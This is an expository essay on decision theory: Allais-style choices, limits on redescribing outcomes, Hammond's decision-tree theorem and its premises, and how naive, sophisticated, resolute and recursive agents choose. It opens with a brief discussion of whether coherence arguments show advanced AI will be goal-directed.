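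Shah has accepted that the theorems have content once someone specifies the outcomes or the scarce resources. He was objecting to the abstract argument that an AI system will be dangerous because it will be intelligent. That argument needs a further reason to think the system will care about a particular kind of outcome. Training might supply one, since a system trained on its results would tend to lose any habit of spending resources only to end up where it started, but that is a claim about training and not part of a theorem. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) draws the weaker conclusion that advanced AI will face some pressure to become more coherent, provided it has some goals to begin with.

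Yudkowsky also discusses a version of the Allais problems. The first choice is between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, and the second is the same with all the chances of winning halved. He imagines someone who prefers the certain million in the first choice and the $5 million gamble in the second. A switch is set to the million, and a coin will be flipped in a minute. If it lands heads, the person gets nothing. If it lands tails, they get whatever the switch selects. Before the flip, they pay a penny to move the switch to the gamble. The coin lands tails, and they pay another penny to move it back.

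Whether this happens depends on why the person prefers the certain million. Suppose they have the utilities from the start of this section, with −10 for winning nothing after turning down a sure million, and know that both offers are coming. Leaving the switch alone is worth 0.5. Moving it and keeping the gamble gives a 45% chance of $5 million and a 5% chance of winning nothing and being disappointed, for a total of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. They therefore leave the switch alone and keep both pennies. So someone who would really be disappointed behaves differently from someone who merely prefers certainty and considers one offer at a time.

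Yudkowsky considers someone who says they value the feeling of certainty. He grants that people may value such feelings, but thinks that the feelings don't fit the formalism and that anyone who pursues them is still following a dominated strategy. The last claim seems too strong, because someone who counts a minute of calm as part of the outcome may not prefer the outcome of any other strategy. His better objection is that it is unwise to put a minute's comfort ahead of millions of dollars or many lives. This is a criticism of the person's values and doesn't show that their choices are inconsistent.

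### Limits on redescription

Philosophers have looked for a rule that permits reasonable redescriptions and excludes the rest. John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991) proposes that we should treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. An outcome in which someone is humiliated differs from one in which they are not, but the colour of a lottery ticket does not make two outcomes different unless there is a good reason to care about it.

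In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) needs a similar rule to answer an objection to his arguments. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A may end up paying a penny for A when they could have kept A for free. To avoid this, they might claim to prefer B to "A minus a penny, when I could have kept A", while still preferring plain "A minus a penny" to B. Gustafsson replies that if we may divide outcomes as finely as we like, any sequence of choices is compatible with rationality. Under his rule, two outcomes are the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between getting one for certain and getting the other for certain. He holds that rationality requires indifference between having something and having it when one could have kept it anyway.

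His rule still allows context to matter. Consider someone who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, but would go mountaineering if the only alternative were staying at home. These preferences form a cycle unless we distinguish staying at home out of cowardice, when the alternative is mountaineering, from staying at home when the alternative is Rome. Gustafsson allows this distinction because it is reasonable to care about cowardice, though not about the alternative for its own sake. Staying at home rather than visiting Rome then has the outcome "at home and not a coward", and someone could in principle have to choose between that outcome and mountaineering. If the person would still choose mountaineering, the cycle is real.

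In the Allais case, the rule counts "getting nothing and being disappointed" as a separate outcome if it is rational to mind the disappointment. It would not count "nothing from lottery B" as a separate outcome merely because the agent's scores require it. But people who disagree about whether it is rational to care about a lottery's overall shape will apply the rule differently, so it cannot settle the argument between Buchak and her critics. The rule is also an awkward standard for comparing behaviour, because two observers could agree about every choice an agent would ever make and still disagree about whether the agent maximises expected utility, since they disagree about what it is reasonable to want.

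### Thornley and the charge of unfalsifiability

The same dispute arose in 2026 on the forum LessWrong, in the comments on *On The Independence Axiom*. Thornley wrote that choosing A and D can be rational for someone who would feel extra disappointment at getting nothing when the chance of it was only 1%. He added that getting nothing with extra disappointment is a different outcome from just getting nothing, so these preferences do not violate independence.

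The post's author answered that this defence makes the independence axiom unfalsifiable. If an observer can always add the chooser's state of mind or the history of the decision to the outcome, no behaviour could violate the axiom, and nobody could use it to show that a choice is irrational. The author distinguishes an abstract version of the axiom, which holds whatever people do, from an applied version, in which outcomes are things like money, goods and lives saved. The applied version rules out some behaviour, and the author says the Allais choices refute it.

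The charge is fair against an observer who invents a new outcome for every awkward choice, but less fair against Thornley, who names a particular feeling, disappointment. Disappointment has causes other than lotteries, and it should be absent when the chooser never learns the result. One commenter proposed a test in which the prizes go to a charity and the chooser never finds out how much it received. If people still took A and D, disappointment could not be the reason. Nobody in the exchange knew of such a study, though one reader said they would still choose A and D. The commenter then worried that the answers might only reflect how useful extra money is to a particular charity. That worry is misplaced if people choose both A and D, because no assignment of utilities to the three sums would lead an expected utility maximiser to choose both.

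The applied version has the opposite weakness. If only money counts, a person who really suffers from disappointment, and weighs it consistently in every choice, violates expected utility theory merely because the observer left out something the person cares about. Whether or not the list of what counts includes feelings, the observer must settle it before looking at the choices and must be able to recognise the same outcome when it appears in another problem.

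We can test a claim that an agent is behaviourally equivalent to an expected utility maximiser by fixing the outcomes first, then asking whether one utility function over them fits everything the agent would choose. If the outcomes are sums of money, the risk-weighted agent fails this test on Allais's two problems. If the outcomes also include disappointment, an agent moved by disappointment can pass, but an agent that feels none and still chooses A and D fails. The test also matters for Hammond's theorem, because Hammond requires that everything relevant to a decision be part of its consequences.

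## Hammond's theorem about decision trees

Hammond's 1988 theorem derives a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries, as well as independence, from premises about how an agent acts in decision trees. In *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, Hammond (1992) objects that decision theorists tend to reduce a problem with several stages to a single choice of a plan, even though choosing a plan rarely commits anyone to carrying it out. An agent that follows a rival to expected utility may make a plan and later abandon it, although nothing unforeseen has happened.

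### The premises

The theorem concerns a behaviour rule, which specifies the moves an agent may make at each choice point of each decision tree. In the earlier example, an agent can take £100 or enter a draw for the choice between £400 and a coin toss for £1000. This tree makes three lotteries available: £100 for certain, a 20% chance of £400 and a 10% chance of £1000. If the agent's rule permits only entering the draw, and then only tossing the coin, the agent ends up with the 10% chance of £1000.

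Hammond's premises are as follows.

- *The rule always permits something.* At every choice point, the rule permits at least one move, and it may permit several. Where the agent can abstain, abstaining counts as a move.
- *Tree invariance.* If two trees make the same lotteries available, the agent ends up with the same lotteries in both, whatever their shape. An agent that ends up with a 10% chance of £1000 in the draw must also pick that lottery if someone offers all three in a single choice.
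- *Separability.* What the agent does at a choice point depends only on what it can still reach from there. An agent that gets through the draw must act as it would if someone had simply offered it £400 or the coin toss.
- *All finite trees.* The rule covers every logically possible finite tree whose outcomes come from a given list. Hammond's reason is that a complete theory should handle any problem that might arise, and hypothetical ones too.
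- *Continuity.* Take a series of trees that differ only in the probabilities at their chance points, and suppose those probabilities approach some limit. If the rule permits a move all along the series, it also permits that move at the limit.
- *State-independence.* The theorem needs this only when some probabilities are unknown. If the state of the world makes no difference to what the agent would get, it makes no difference to what the agent chooses.

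The argument for tree invariance is that only outcomes matter, and the shape of a tree is not an outcome. Hammond calls separability almost tautological. Once the agent reaches a choice point, it faces only the rest of the tree, and an earlier recommendation about what to do there has no force. If the agent cares about keeping a resolution, the outcome should include whether the agent kept it.

The fourth premise's one restriction is that every branch at a chance point must have a positive probability. Without it, independence would require the agent to be indifferent between any x and any y, because if the chance of getting x or y were zero, both mixtures with z would be z. The restriction is awkward in game theory, where we often need to know how players would respond to a move that has no chance of happening. Hammond therefore extended the argument to infinitely small probabilities in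 *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, and independence still follows.

The names of these premises cause confusion because papers use them differently. Hammond calls tree invariance "consequentialism" and separability "consistency" or "dynamic consistency". Hill (2020), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, uses "consequentialism" for separability, which means ignoring the history of the tree at each choice point. He uses "dynamic consistency" to mean that an agent's preferences between plans agree with its preferences once the planned-for situation arrives, so it follows through on its plans. *Consequentialism in dynamic games* uses "consequentialism" more broadly, to mean that a person evaluates an act only by its possible consequences.

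Some economists have concluded that dynamic consistency places no restriction on preferences, others that it requires betweenness, and others that it allows only expected utility. These conclusions are compatible because the economists combined dynamic consistency with different assumptions and did not always mean the same thing by it.

### From one choice to a mixture

Suppose the agent's rule permits only x when the choice is between x and y. Let z be any third lottery and α any probability between 0 and 1. Independence then follows in four steps.

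1. Put the choice behind a chance point. With probability α, the agent reaches the choice between x and y, and otherwise it gets z.
2. If the agent reaches the choice, it picks x. Only x and y are still available, so separability requires it to do what it does when someone offers the two on their own.
3. Seen from the start, the agent therefore gets x with probability α and z otherwise. The other lottery that this tree made available was y with probability α and z otherwise.
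4. Offer the agent these two mixtures in a single choice. The same lotteries are available as before, so tree invariance requires it to pick the mixture with x.

If the rule permits both x and y, the same steps show that it permits both mixtures. The choice between x and y therefore always determines the choice between the mixtures. The third step relies on Reduction, which Hammond includes in his definition of the lotteries available in a tree.

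Allais's problems show what happens to an agent that violates independence. The risk-weighted agent picks a 10/11 chance of $5 million over $1 million for certain. If the agent has an 11% chance of facing this choice and otherwise gets $1 million, taking the certain million gives lottery A overall, and taking the gamble gives lottery B.

If the agent satisfies separability, it takes the gamble when it reaches the choice point, so it ends up with B. But it picks A when offered A and B in a single choice, which violates tree invariance. It could satisfy tree invariance by taking the certain million in the tree, but it would then turn down a gamble that it accepts whenever it faces only those two options, which violates separability. An expected utility maximiser never has this problem, because it takes the gamble in the tree if and only if it prefers B to A.

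An agent can easily satisfy either premise alone. Hammond points out that even a naive agent, which plans without foreseeing that it will change its mind, satisfies separability. Its behaviour usually violates tree invariance, though. An agent that makes its best plan at the start and always carries it out can satisfy tree invariance whatever its ranking of lotteries.

The economist Mark Machina objected that arguments of this kind assume what they set out to prove. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) reports that he regarded Hammond's consequentialism as essentially a dynamic version of the separability that people who reject expected utility already reject. The derivation isn't logically circular, since separability without tree invariance is compatible with any ranking. But Machina is right that it won't persuade people who reject separability. If they think the value of a gamble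 depends on what the other branches offer, they have the same reason to think so after those branches have failed to occur.

### From menus to a ranking

The premises also imply that the agent has a ranking of lotteries and always picks the best one available. The agent ranks x at least as high as y if its rule permits x when only x and y are available, and ranks them equally if the rule permits both. This ranking is complete because the rule permits at least one of any two lotteries.

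Transitivity is harder to derive. Suppose an agent picks Cardiff over Bangkok, Bangkok over Amsterdam, and Amsterdam over Cardiff. When offered all three cities at once, it must pick one, so suppose its rule permits Cardiff. Now suppose it faces the same three cities in a tree, where it can either take Bangkok immediately or go on to a second choice between Cardiff and Amsterdam. Separability implies that it would pick Amsterdam at the second choice, so it can never end up in Cardiff. But tree invariance requires Cardiff to be a possible result, because the same three cities are available as in the single choice. Similar trees rule out Bangkok and Amsterdam. So a rule that always permits at least one option can't produce this cycle and satisfy both separability and tree invariance.

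The general proof uses the same kind of tree. Take a menu of lotteries that includes x and y, and move these two to a second choice point, leaving the rest at the first. If the rule permits x from the whole menu, some permitted path through the tree must lead to x. This has two consequences:

- The rule permits x at the second choice point, so the agent ranks x at least as high as y.
- The rule permits going on to the second choice point. If the agent also ranks y at least as high as x, the rule permits y there, and therefore permits y from the whole menu.

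Suppose the agent ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z. When all three are on the menu, the rule permits at least one of them. By the second point, if it permits z, it also permits y, and if it permits y, it also permits x. So it permits x in every case, and by the first point the agent ranks x at least as high as z.

A commenter on Grilo's summary of the theorem noted that completeness follows almost automatically. If an agent cannot compare two options and so would take either, its rule permits both, and under the theorem the two count as equally good. For a single pair, the agent's behaviour doesn't show whether it is indifferent between the options or unable to compare them. Whether the revealed ranking settles what the agent prefers is a further question.

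The premises demand more, though, when the agent faces several pairs of options. Suppose an agent cannot compare a trip to Cardiff with a trip to Bangkok and would take either, and would still take either if someone added £5 to the Cardiff trip. It would take Cardiff with £5 over Cardiff without. If we record the first two answers as indifference, the three answers are not transitive, so this agent must violate tree invariance or separability somewhere. The requirement to permit something makes the revealed ranking complete, but only the other premises make it transitive.

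### What continuity adds

The premises other than continuity and state-independence do not imply expected utility. Hammond gives a counterexample with three outcomes, in which the agent first compares the probabilities of one outcome and considers the others only to break ties. Suppose, for example, that the outcomes are death, nothing and £10. The agent picks the lottery with the lowest risk of death, and breaks ties by picking the one with the highest chance of £10.

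This ranking is complete and transitive. It also satisfies independence, since mixing two lotteries with a third shrinks the differences between them without reversing any. But suppose two options each carry a 10% risk of death, and the first pays a survivor £10 while the second pays nothing. The agent takes the first option, but switches to the second if we raise the first's risk of death by any amount. No utility function that puts £10 above nothing gives this result, because a small enough extra risk would always be worth taking.

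Continuity excludes such agents. If the ranking is continuous as well as complete, transitive and independent, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem implies that the agent maximises the expected value of some utility function. But an observer could still match the cautious agent's choices to expected utility maximisation over any finite list of offers by assigning death a low enough utility.

Every expected utility maximiser also satisfies the premises for known probabilities. A behaviour rule is therefore behaviourally equivalent to an expected utility maximiser over all finite trees with positive probabilities if and only if it satisfies those premises.

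### When nobody has supplied the odds

Hammond's theorem also covers trees with event points. If a choice comes after an event point instead of a chance point, the same four steps yield a form of the sure-thing principle.

In Ellsberg's urn example, suppose the agent first learns whether the ball is yellow. If it isn't, the agent chooses between a bet that pays $100 if the ball is red and one that pays $100 if it is black. If it is, the agent gets nothing in the first version of the tree and $100 in the second. After learning that the ball isn't yellow, the agent faces the same choice in both versions, so separability requires it to bet the same way. The two versions offer the same options as Ellsberg's first and second choices respectively. By tree invariance, an agent that bets on red in the first choice must therefore bet on "red or yellow" in the second. Most people in Ellsberg's account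 bet on "black or yellow" instead, and so does the maxmin agent.

This still does not give the agent probabilities. Suppose an agent always treats £1 if it rains as worth twice as much as £1 if it stays dry. It could think rain has a probability of 2/3 and find money equally useful in both cases, or it could make the same choices because it thinks rain has a probability of 1/2 and finds money twice as useful when it rains.

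State-independence requires the agent to rank lotteries over outcomes the same way in every state, which selects the first explanation. Hammond also needs at least three outcomes that the agent ranks differently, and his strict form of the sure-thing principle implies that every state has positive probability. An agent that violates only state-independence still maximises a sum of values across states, so state-independence matters more for measuring the agent's beliefs than for predicting its choices.

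State-independence is often unrealistic because some states, such as a fatal accident, make some outcomes impossible. Hammond's 2022 paper on prerationality relaxes this assumption by letting the possible outcomes vary from state to state, provided that a single ranking covers the outcomes of all states.

### Predictable regret

In the 2022 paper, Hammond also changes his starting point to pairwise comparisons, which record, for any two lotteries, whether choosing one of them would be regrettable. He calls these comparisons prerational if some behaviour rule for all finite trees fits them and always avoids predictably regrettable results.

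Regret here means recognising a mistake that the agent could have spotted in advance, not disappointment at bad luck or the feeling that regret theory builds into its outcomes. Hammond takes the idea from an example Savage gave when explaining why he had changed his mind about Allais's problems. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to order it with a radio, which brings the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems small. Then he realises that if he already owned the car, he would certainly not spend $93.85 on a radio for it.

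Hammond proves that the comparisons are prerational if and only if they are complete and transitive and satisfy independence and the strict sure-thing principle. Hammond (2022), in *Prerational Social Preferences with Risk, Uncertainty, and Enlivenment*, gives a simpler version for known probabilities, which does not need the sure-thing principle. If the comparisons are also continuous and strictly rank at least three lotteries from best to worst, they are prerational if and only if an expected utility function represents them.

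The risk-weighted agent's comparisons fail this test. In the tree that leads to A or B, the certain million is regrettable by the agent's comparison of the two options at the choice point, and the gamble is regrettable by its comparison of A with B, so the agent can't avoid a regrettable choice.

Completeness is again part of the set-up. Every set of available lotteries must contain at least one that is not regrettable, so for any pair the agent regrets either one or neither. Hammond mentions Kierkegaard's line that you will regret it whether you do it or not, and takes it to be about feelings that may be unavoidable. By a "regrettable" lottery, he means one the agent should avoid because something more suitable is available.

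An agent may revise its plan at every choice point, and Hammond accepts that planned behaviour is typically inconsistent over time. He considers this irrelevant because only the moves an agent actually makes have results. Actual behaviour satisfies separability by construction, since each move comes from the plan the agent has when it reaches that choice point.

The new version still assumes the disputed premises. Separability is now part of the definition of a behaviour rule, and tree invariance is part of the definition of prerationality. Someone who would carry out the plan that gives A can reply that they will not regret taking the certain million, because they don't evaluate it in isolation. The new version does make it clearer that the theorem tests whether a set of pairwise comparisons could guide an agent through every tree. The agent need not be following any such rule.

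### Related results

Edi Karni and David Schmeidler reached a similar conclusion in *Atemporal Dynamic Consistency and Expected Utility Theory* (1991), but they started from preferences instead of behaviour. Their agent has preferences over lotteries that play out in several stages. They show that these preferences satisfy independence if they meet three conditions, called separability, following through and Reduction here.

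Suppose the agent prefers x to y. By separability, it still prefers x when it reaches the choice between them in a larger tree. If it follows through, its initial preference between the two plans must agree with this later preference, so it prefers the plan that leads to x. By Reduction, comparing the plans is the same as comparing the mixtures. This argument uses following through and Reduction together where Hammond uses tree invariance.

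Machina's alternative to separability allows an agent at a later choice point to take into account the risks it has already borne. Border and Segal (1994), in *Dynamic Consistency Implies Approximately Expected Utility Preferences*, studied agents that are dynamically consistent in this sense. They assumed that the agent's preferences are differentiable, which roughly means that a small change in the probabilities has a nearly proportional effect on a lottery's score. They proved that after a low-probability event, such an agent's preferences are close to those of an expected utility maximiser, and that they get closer as the event's probability falls.

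We can see this with the risk-weighted agent. Suppose it reaches a choice with probability α, and would otherwise have received an even chance of nothing or $5 million. Let it evaluate each option p together with that other branch, as Machina proposes. With r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2, the score of the whole lottery is a constant plus

α × [(1 − α) × (expected utility of p) + α × (risk-weighted score of p)].

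When α is 1, the agent uses only its risk-weighted scores and chooses A over B. As α falls, expected utility gets more weight. B has the higher expected utility, so the agent chooses B once α is below about 0.90. For very small α, it ranks almost every pair of options by expected utility.

But the utilities in the approximation depend on the other branch. If the agent would otherwise have received $1 million for certain, it acts at small α almost as if $5 million were worth no more than $1 million, and it takes A over B at every α. The agent resembles an expected utility maximiser in each rare situation, but not the same one each time, so the result does not make it behaviourally equivalent to any single maximiser.

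If the other branch pays nothing for certain, the agent does not approach expected utility. The score is then α² times the risk-weighted score of the option, so the ranking is the same for every α. The differentiable approximation does not help here because its leading term is zero. Segal (1997), in *Dynamic consistency and reference points*, found a more general exception. If an agent's preferences can differ at each point of a tree, they can satisfy Reduction and dynamic consistency without converging to expected utility. One set of equally good lotteries must then be closed under mixing, as every such set is under expected utility, but the others can have any shape.

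*Decision theory and the “almost implies near” phenomenon* (Chambers and Echenique, 2025) also shows that if preferences approximately satisfy an axiom such as independence, their utility representation is close to the standard one. An agent that violates the axiom only slightly therefore comes close to maximising expected utility. Neither result supports the claim that a very different rule must produce the same behaviour in ordinary choices.

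### What a different rule has to give up

The equivalence is exact if all the premises hold. An agent that always permits some option and satisfies continuity, but does not behave like an expected utility maximiser, must violate separability or tree invariance, or satisfy them only over a restricted set of trees. Some decision rules violate separability because they carry out an earlier plan or count risks already borne. Others violate tree invariance, so their choices depend on the order in which the options arrive. An agent that rejects Reduction, for example because it cares whether a risk resolves in one draw or two, also violates tree invariance.

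The proof can fail if the trees are restricted. If an agent only faces single choices, with no chance points before them, separability doesn't constrain it. Tree invariance then requires only that it choose the same way whenever it is offered the same lotteries. The risk-weighted agent satisfies both conditions and still takes A and D in Allais's problems.

Less drastic restrictions also allow some departure from expected utility. In the two-stage trees studied in *Dynamic Choice and Nonexpected Utility* (1998), rank-dependent and betweenness models can depart from it in at most one stage.

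Hammond's premise about all finite trees also limits how far a defender of expected utility can redescribe the outcomes. The philosopher Bernard Williams and the economist Amartya Sen had pointed out that one could widen the idea of a consequence to include everything relevant to an act. Hammond accepts that this makes his consequentialism a tautology, and says that the theory has meaning only once we specify a particular list of consequences. He prefers to argue about what belongs on that list.

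But everything on the list must also be able to appear at the end of any branch. Suppose we explain the choice of A and D by adding "nothing, after giving up a sure million" to the list. The premise then requires the agent's rule to cover trees in which the agent receives this outcome without having had a million to give up. Nobody could build such a tree, so nobody could observe what the agent would do in it. If we leave these trees out, the derivation of independence can lack trees it needs. Hammond insists on including hypothetical problems, so he has to keep them in, which is easier to defend for an ideal theory than for a prediction about behaviour. Sums of money avoid this problem because we can put any sum at the end of any branch.

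## Decision rules built to act over several stages

An agent whose ranking of lotteries departs from expected utility can still use that ranking to choose in decision trees, provided that the agent gives up one of Hammond's premises. Decision theorists have described several procedures for this, each of which turns a complete ranking, such as the risk-weighted one, into instructions for every finite tree.

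Any one of these procedures shows that an agent with complete preferences can behave differently from every expected utility maximiser, if the procedure always prescribes an action and no single utility function fits everything it prescribes. Whether it would be rational to follow such a procedure is a separate question, on which philosophers disagree.

### Four ways to use a ranking

A *naive* agent lists the plans open to it, works out which lottery each plan leads to, and takes the first step of the best one. At the next choice point it starts again with the plans that remain and ignores what it planned before. It never asks whether it will carry out its plan. (Gustafsson distinguishes naive choice from myopic choice, in which the agent treats each choice as the only one it will ever make.)

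A *sophisticated* agent works backwards from the last choice points. It predicts what it would do there and rules out the other moves. It then moves to the choice points just before those and compares the lotteries it can still expect to reach. Ulysses is sophisticated when he has his crew tie him to the mast, because he predicts that he would otherwise steer towards the Sirens. The idea goes back to the economist Robert Strotz's 1956 work on consistent planning.

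A *resolute* agent compares all the plans at the start and carries out the best one without reconsidering. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended this approach in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990).

A *recursive* agent also works backwards, but it replaces each later choice with a sure outcome that it finds as good as the best option there. It then treats the earlier part of the tree as if it led to that outcome. The economist Uzi Segal analysed this method in 1990.

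When the sophisticated agent looks ahead to a later choice, it tracks every outcome that might follow and combines all the probabilities into one lottery, whereas the recursive agent keeps only a single value for each later choice point. The two methods give the same results with expected utility, because the expected utility of a whole tree depends only on the expected utilities of its branches, but they can give different results with other rankings.

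### The four agents in two trees

In each of two decision trees, an agent has an 11% chance of reaching a choice between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. If it does not reach the choice, it gets $1 million in Tree 1 and nothing in Tree 2. In Tree 1, planning to take the certain $1 million amounts to lottery A, and planning to gamble amounts to lottery B. In Tree 2, the same plans amount to lotteries C and D. The trees are Allais's two problems, except that the choice comes after a chance event.

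Suppose all four agents use the risk-weighted ranking with r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2. Considered alone, the gamble scores (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.653, and the certain million scores 1.

At the start of Tree 1, the naive agent plans to play safe because it ranks A above B. If it reaches the choice, it compares 1.653 with 1 and gambles. The sophisticated agent knows from the start that it will gamble, but it has no earlier move to change, so it gambles as well. The recursive agent makes the same comparison as the naive agent and gambles too. Only the resolute agent sticks to the safe plan. In Tree 2, all four agents gamble because they rank D above C.

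| Agent | Separability | Tree invariance | Following through | Tree 1 | Tree 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | yes | no | no | gambles | gambles |
| Sophisticated | yes | no | yes | gambles | gambles |
| Resolute | no | yes | yes | plays safe | gambles |
| Recursive | yes | no | yes | gambles | gambles |
| Expected utility maximiser with the same utilities | yes | yes | yes | gambles | gambles |

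The sophisticated agent never adopts a plan it will abandon, but at the start of Tree 1 it prefers playing safe, and at the choice point it prefers gambling. It therefore lacks dynamic consistency in the stricter sense, which requires earlier and later preferences to agree. The recursive agent is consistent in this sense because it prefers gambling in Tree 1 from the start.

The naive, sophisticated and recursive agents behave in these two trees as some expected utility maximiser would. Any maximiser that gives $5 million a utility above 1.1 gambles in both. The resolute agent ends up with A and D, the pair that no maximiser strictly prefers. (A maximiser with a utility of exactly 1.1 is indifferent in both trees and might happen to make the same choices.)

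The other three agents are still not behaviourally equivalent to expected utility maximisers in general. All four agents take A and D when offered Allais's four lotteries in two single choices. An observer who had seen the naive agent only in Trees 1 and 2 would notice nothing unusual until they also saw it choose directly between A and B.

### Adding a way in

The agents differ more when they have a choice before the chance point. Suppose an agent can take $1 million and leave, or enter Tree 1 and receive a bonus worth 0.001 in utility, whatever happens there. Adding the same utility to every outcome raises the score by that amount.

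- The naive agent enters, because entering and playing safe scores 1.001. It then gambles if it reaches the choice, so it ends up with a lottery that scores 0.9911 by its own ranking, which is worse than leaving.
- The sophisticated agent foresees the gamble and leaves with $1 million.
- The resolute agent enters and plays safe.
- The recursive agent enters and gambles, as it intended to do.

Leaving here, and gambling when it starts inside Tree 1, gives the sophisticated agent a pattern that no expected utility maximiser shares. A maximiser that is willing to gamble at the choice point finds the gamble at least as good as the certain million. By independence, it finds B at least as good as A, so with the bonus it would certainly enter. The sophisticated agent keeps separability and plans perfectly well around its own future conduct, and it still behaves differently. (It would even pay a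 little for someone to bind it to the safe option.)

If we replace the bonus with an entry fee worth 0.005, only the recursive agent enters, because it values the tree differently from the others. If they entered, the naive and resolute agents would pay for the million they could have had anyway, and the sophisticated agent would pay for B.

### Why the recursive agent likes Tree 1

Segal (1990), in *Two-Stage Lotteries without the Reduction Axiom*, studied lotteries whose prizes are tickets for other lotteries. His compound independence axiom requires that replacing one ticket with a ticket the agent prefers produces a two-stage lottery the agent prefers to the original. Segal showed that compound independence, Reduction and continuity together imply expected utility. Either compound independence or Reduction without the other is compatible with any ranking of one-stage lotteries.

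The risk-weighted agent cannot satisfy both Reduction and compound independence. It prefers a ticket for the gamble to a ticket for the certain million, so in Tree 1 the two axioms together would require it to prefer B to A, which it does not. The resolute agent keeps Reduction and gives up compound independence, and the recursive agent does the opposite.

The recursive agent first finds the sum of money that it likes exactly as much as the gamble. This sum has a utility of 1.653, so it lies between $1 million and $5 million. The agent then treats Tree 1 as an 11% chance of that sum and otherwise $1 million, which it scores at 1 + 0.11² × 0.653, or about 1.008. It therefore prefers Tree 1 to a certain million. Lottery B offers the same prizes at the same probabilities in a single draw, but the agent scores it at 0.9901 and takes the certain million instead.

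Splitting a risk into stages can also make it less attractive. Suppose a lottery pays nothing for no heads in two fair coin tosses, $1 million for one and $5 million for two. If the agent learns only the final result, the lottery scores (3/4)² + (1/4)² = 0.625. If it watches the tosses one at a time, heads on the first leaves an even chance of $1 million or $5 million, which scores 1.25, and tails leaves an even chance of nothing or $1 million, which scores 0.25. Before the first toss, the agent therefore faces an even chance of 1.25 or 0.25, which scores only 0.25 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.5.

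The recursive agent would therefore give something up to have both coins tossed where it can't see them, even though it has no decision to make between the tosses. An expected utility maximiser that cares only about money would give up nothing for this.

The recursive method works for any continuous ranking in which every lottery has a sure equivalent, and it never leads the agent to abandon its plan. Its weakness is that the agent needs to know what counts as a stage. Lottery B can be run as one spin of a wheel with a hundred slots, or as a first spin that decides whether there will be a second. The recursive agent treats these two arrangements differently. Anyone who thinks that only the prizes and their probabilities matter will find this arbitrary. But people may behave similarly, as Segal reports evidence that decision makers do not always obey Reduction but seem to satisfy compound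 independence.

### Looking back at risks that have passed

The resolute agent satisfies tree invariance, but it behaves differently at two choice points that offer exactly the same options. It takes the million in Tree 1 and gambles in Tree 2, solely because the trees differ in what it would have received if it had not reached the choice.

Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989) gives a well-known example of someone for whom the past matters in this way. A mother has a single treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a fair coin than give it to either directly. If the only outcomes are "Abigail gets it" and "Benjamin gets it", no expected utility maximiser has this preference, because expected utility ranks a coin toss between two equally good outcomes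 exactly as high as either outcome.

The mother tosses the coin and Abigail wins. Benjamin then points out that his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, and asks her to toss again. If the mother satisfied separability, she would have to agree, since she has the same options as before. She would also have to agree after every later toss, so neither child would ever get the treat. Instead, she tells Benjamin that he has had his chance.

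Machina argues that a risk someone has borne is gone because they have consumed it, but that this doesn't make it irrelevant. Benjamin's mother valued giving him a half chance of the treat, and he has already had that chance.

A defender of expected utility can redescribe this example. Benja Fallenstein, who defended expected utility in a 2012 post, did this for a similar case, in which a parent decides which child should have a car. According to *On The Independence Axiom*, Fallenstein's answer is that if the parent cares about how the choice is made, the outcome should already include it. In the treat example, "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" is then a better outcome than "Abigail gets the treat because her mother picked her", and the mother can maximise expected utility.

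This answer is convincing for the mother, who cares about fairness, but less so for a resolute agent in Tree 1 that cares only about money and the overall spread of its chances. Still, the example shows that some sensible people let the past affect their choices, so separability is less obvious than Hammond thought.

An agent that looks back also has to decide how to treat choices it never got to make. Suppose a coin toss sends the risk-weighted agent into one of two rooms, and each room offers either $1 million for certain or a 71% chance of $5 million, which the agent finds equally good. The agent dislikes a coin toss between these two options, so it prefers taking the same option in both rooms to taking the million in one and the gamble in the other. Once it is in a room, its best choice therefore depends on what it would have done in the other.

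Most writers on resolute choice assume that the agent holds fixed what it would have chosen elsewhere. Peter Wakker calls this committed updating in *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?* Under committed updating, an agent that would have taken the million in the other room takes it in this one too. Wakker proposes strategic updating instead, which follows the principles of resolute choice without treating those other choices as fixed. An expected utility maximiser needs neither method, because if it finds the options equally good, it can choose differently in the two rooms and lose nothing.

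Resolute agents also need a starting point for their plans. Suppose an agent had an 89% chance of receiving $1 million, did not receive it, and now faces the choice between a certain million and the gamble. It plays safe if it made its plan before that chance was resolved, but gambles if it starts planning only now. Nearly every real choice comes after some earlier risk, so to predict what a resolute agent will do, we need to know when it made its plan as well as its ranking and its present options.

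### The objection that resolute agents abandon their preferences

A serious difficulty for resolute choice is explaining why the agent takes the million at the choice point in Tree 1, when it would have gambled if someone had simply offered it the same two options.

Gustafsson considers six accounts of what a resolute agent does at such a point, and argues that none defends the agent's original preferences. Thornley, commenting on *On The Independence Axiom*, condenses the main argument into a dilemma. Either the agent acts against its preference at the moment of choice, or it has changed its preferences and no longer defends the original ones.

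Suppose the agent still prefers the gamble but takes the million because it planned to. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational, because preferences between complete descriptions of what might happen should already reflect everything the agent cares about. The agent might reply that the plan serves its ends, since the plan was better than the alternatives at the start. Gustafsson answers that this was a good reason to adopt the plan but is no longer a reason to follow it, because the agent is now choosing between following the plan and taking the gamble, and it prefers the gamble.

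Now suppose that adopting the plan changed the agent's preferences, so that it does prefer the million when it reaches the choice. It then acts on its preferences. But if an agent must acquire different preferences to do well, this seems to count against its original ones. Gustafsson likewise takes the defeat of money pumps to support money-pump arguments.

He adds that the original tree left out the option of changing one's preferences. If we include this option, we can also suppose that taking it has a drawback for the agent. If the drawback is large enough, the agent will not choose the option and will still have the problem it was trying to escape.

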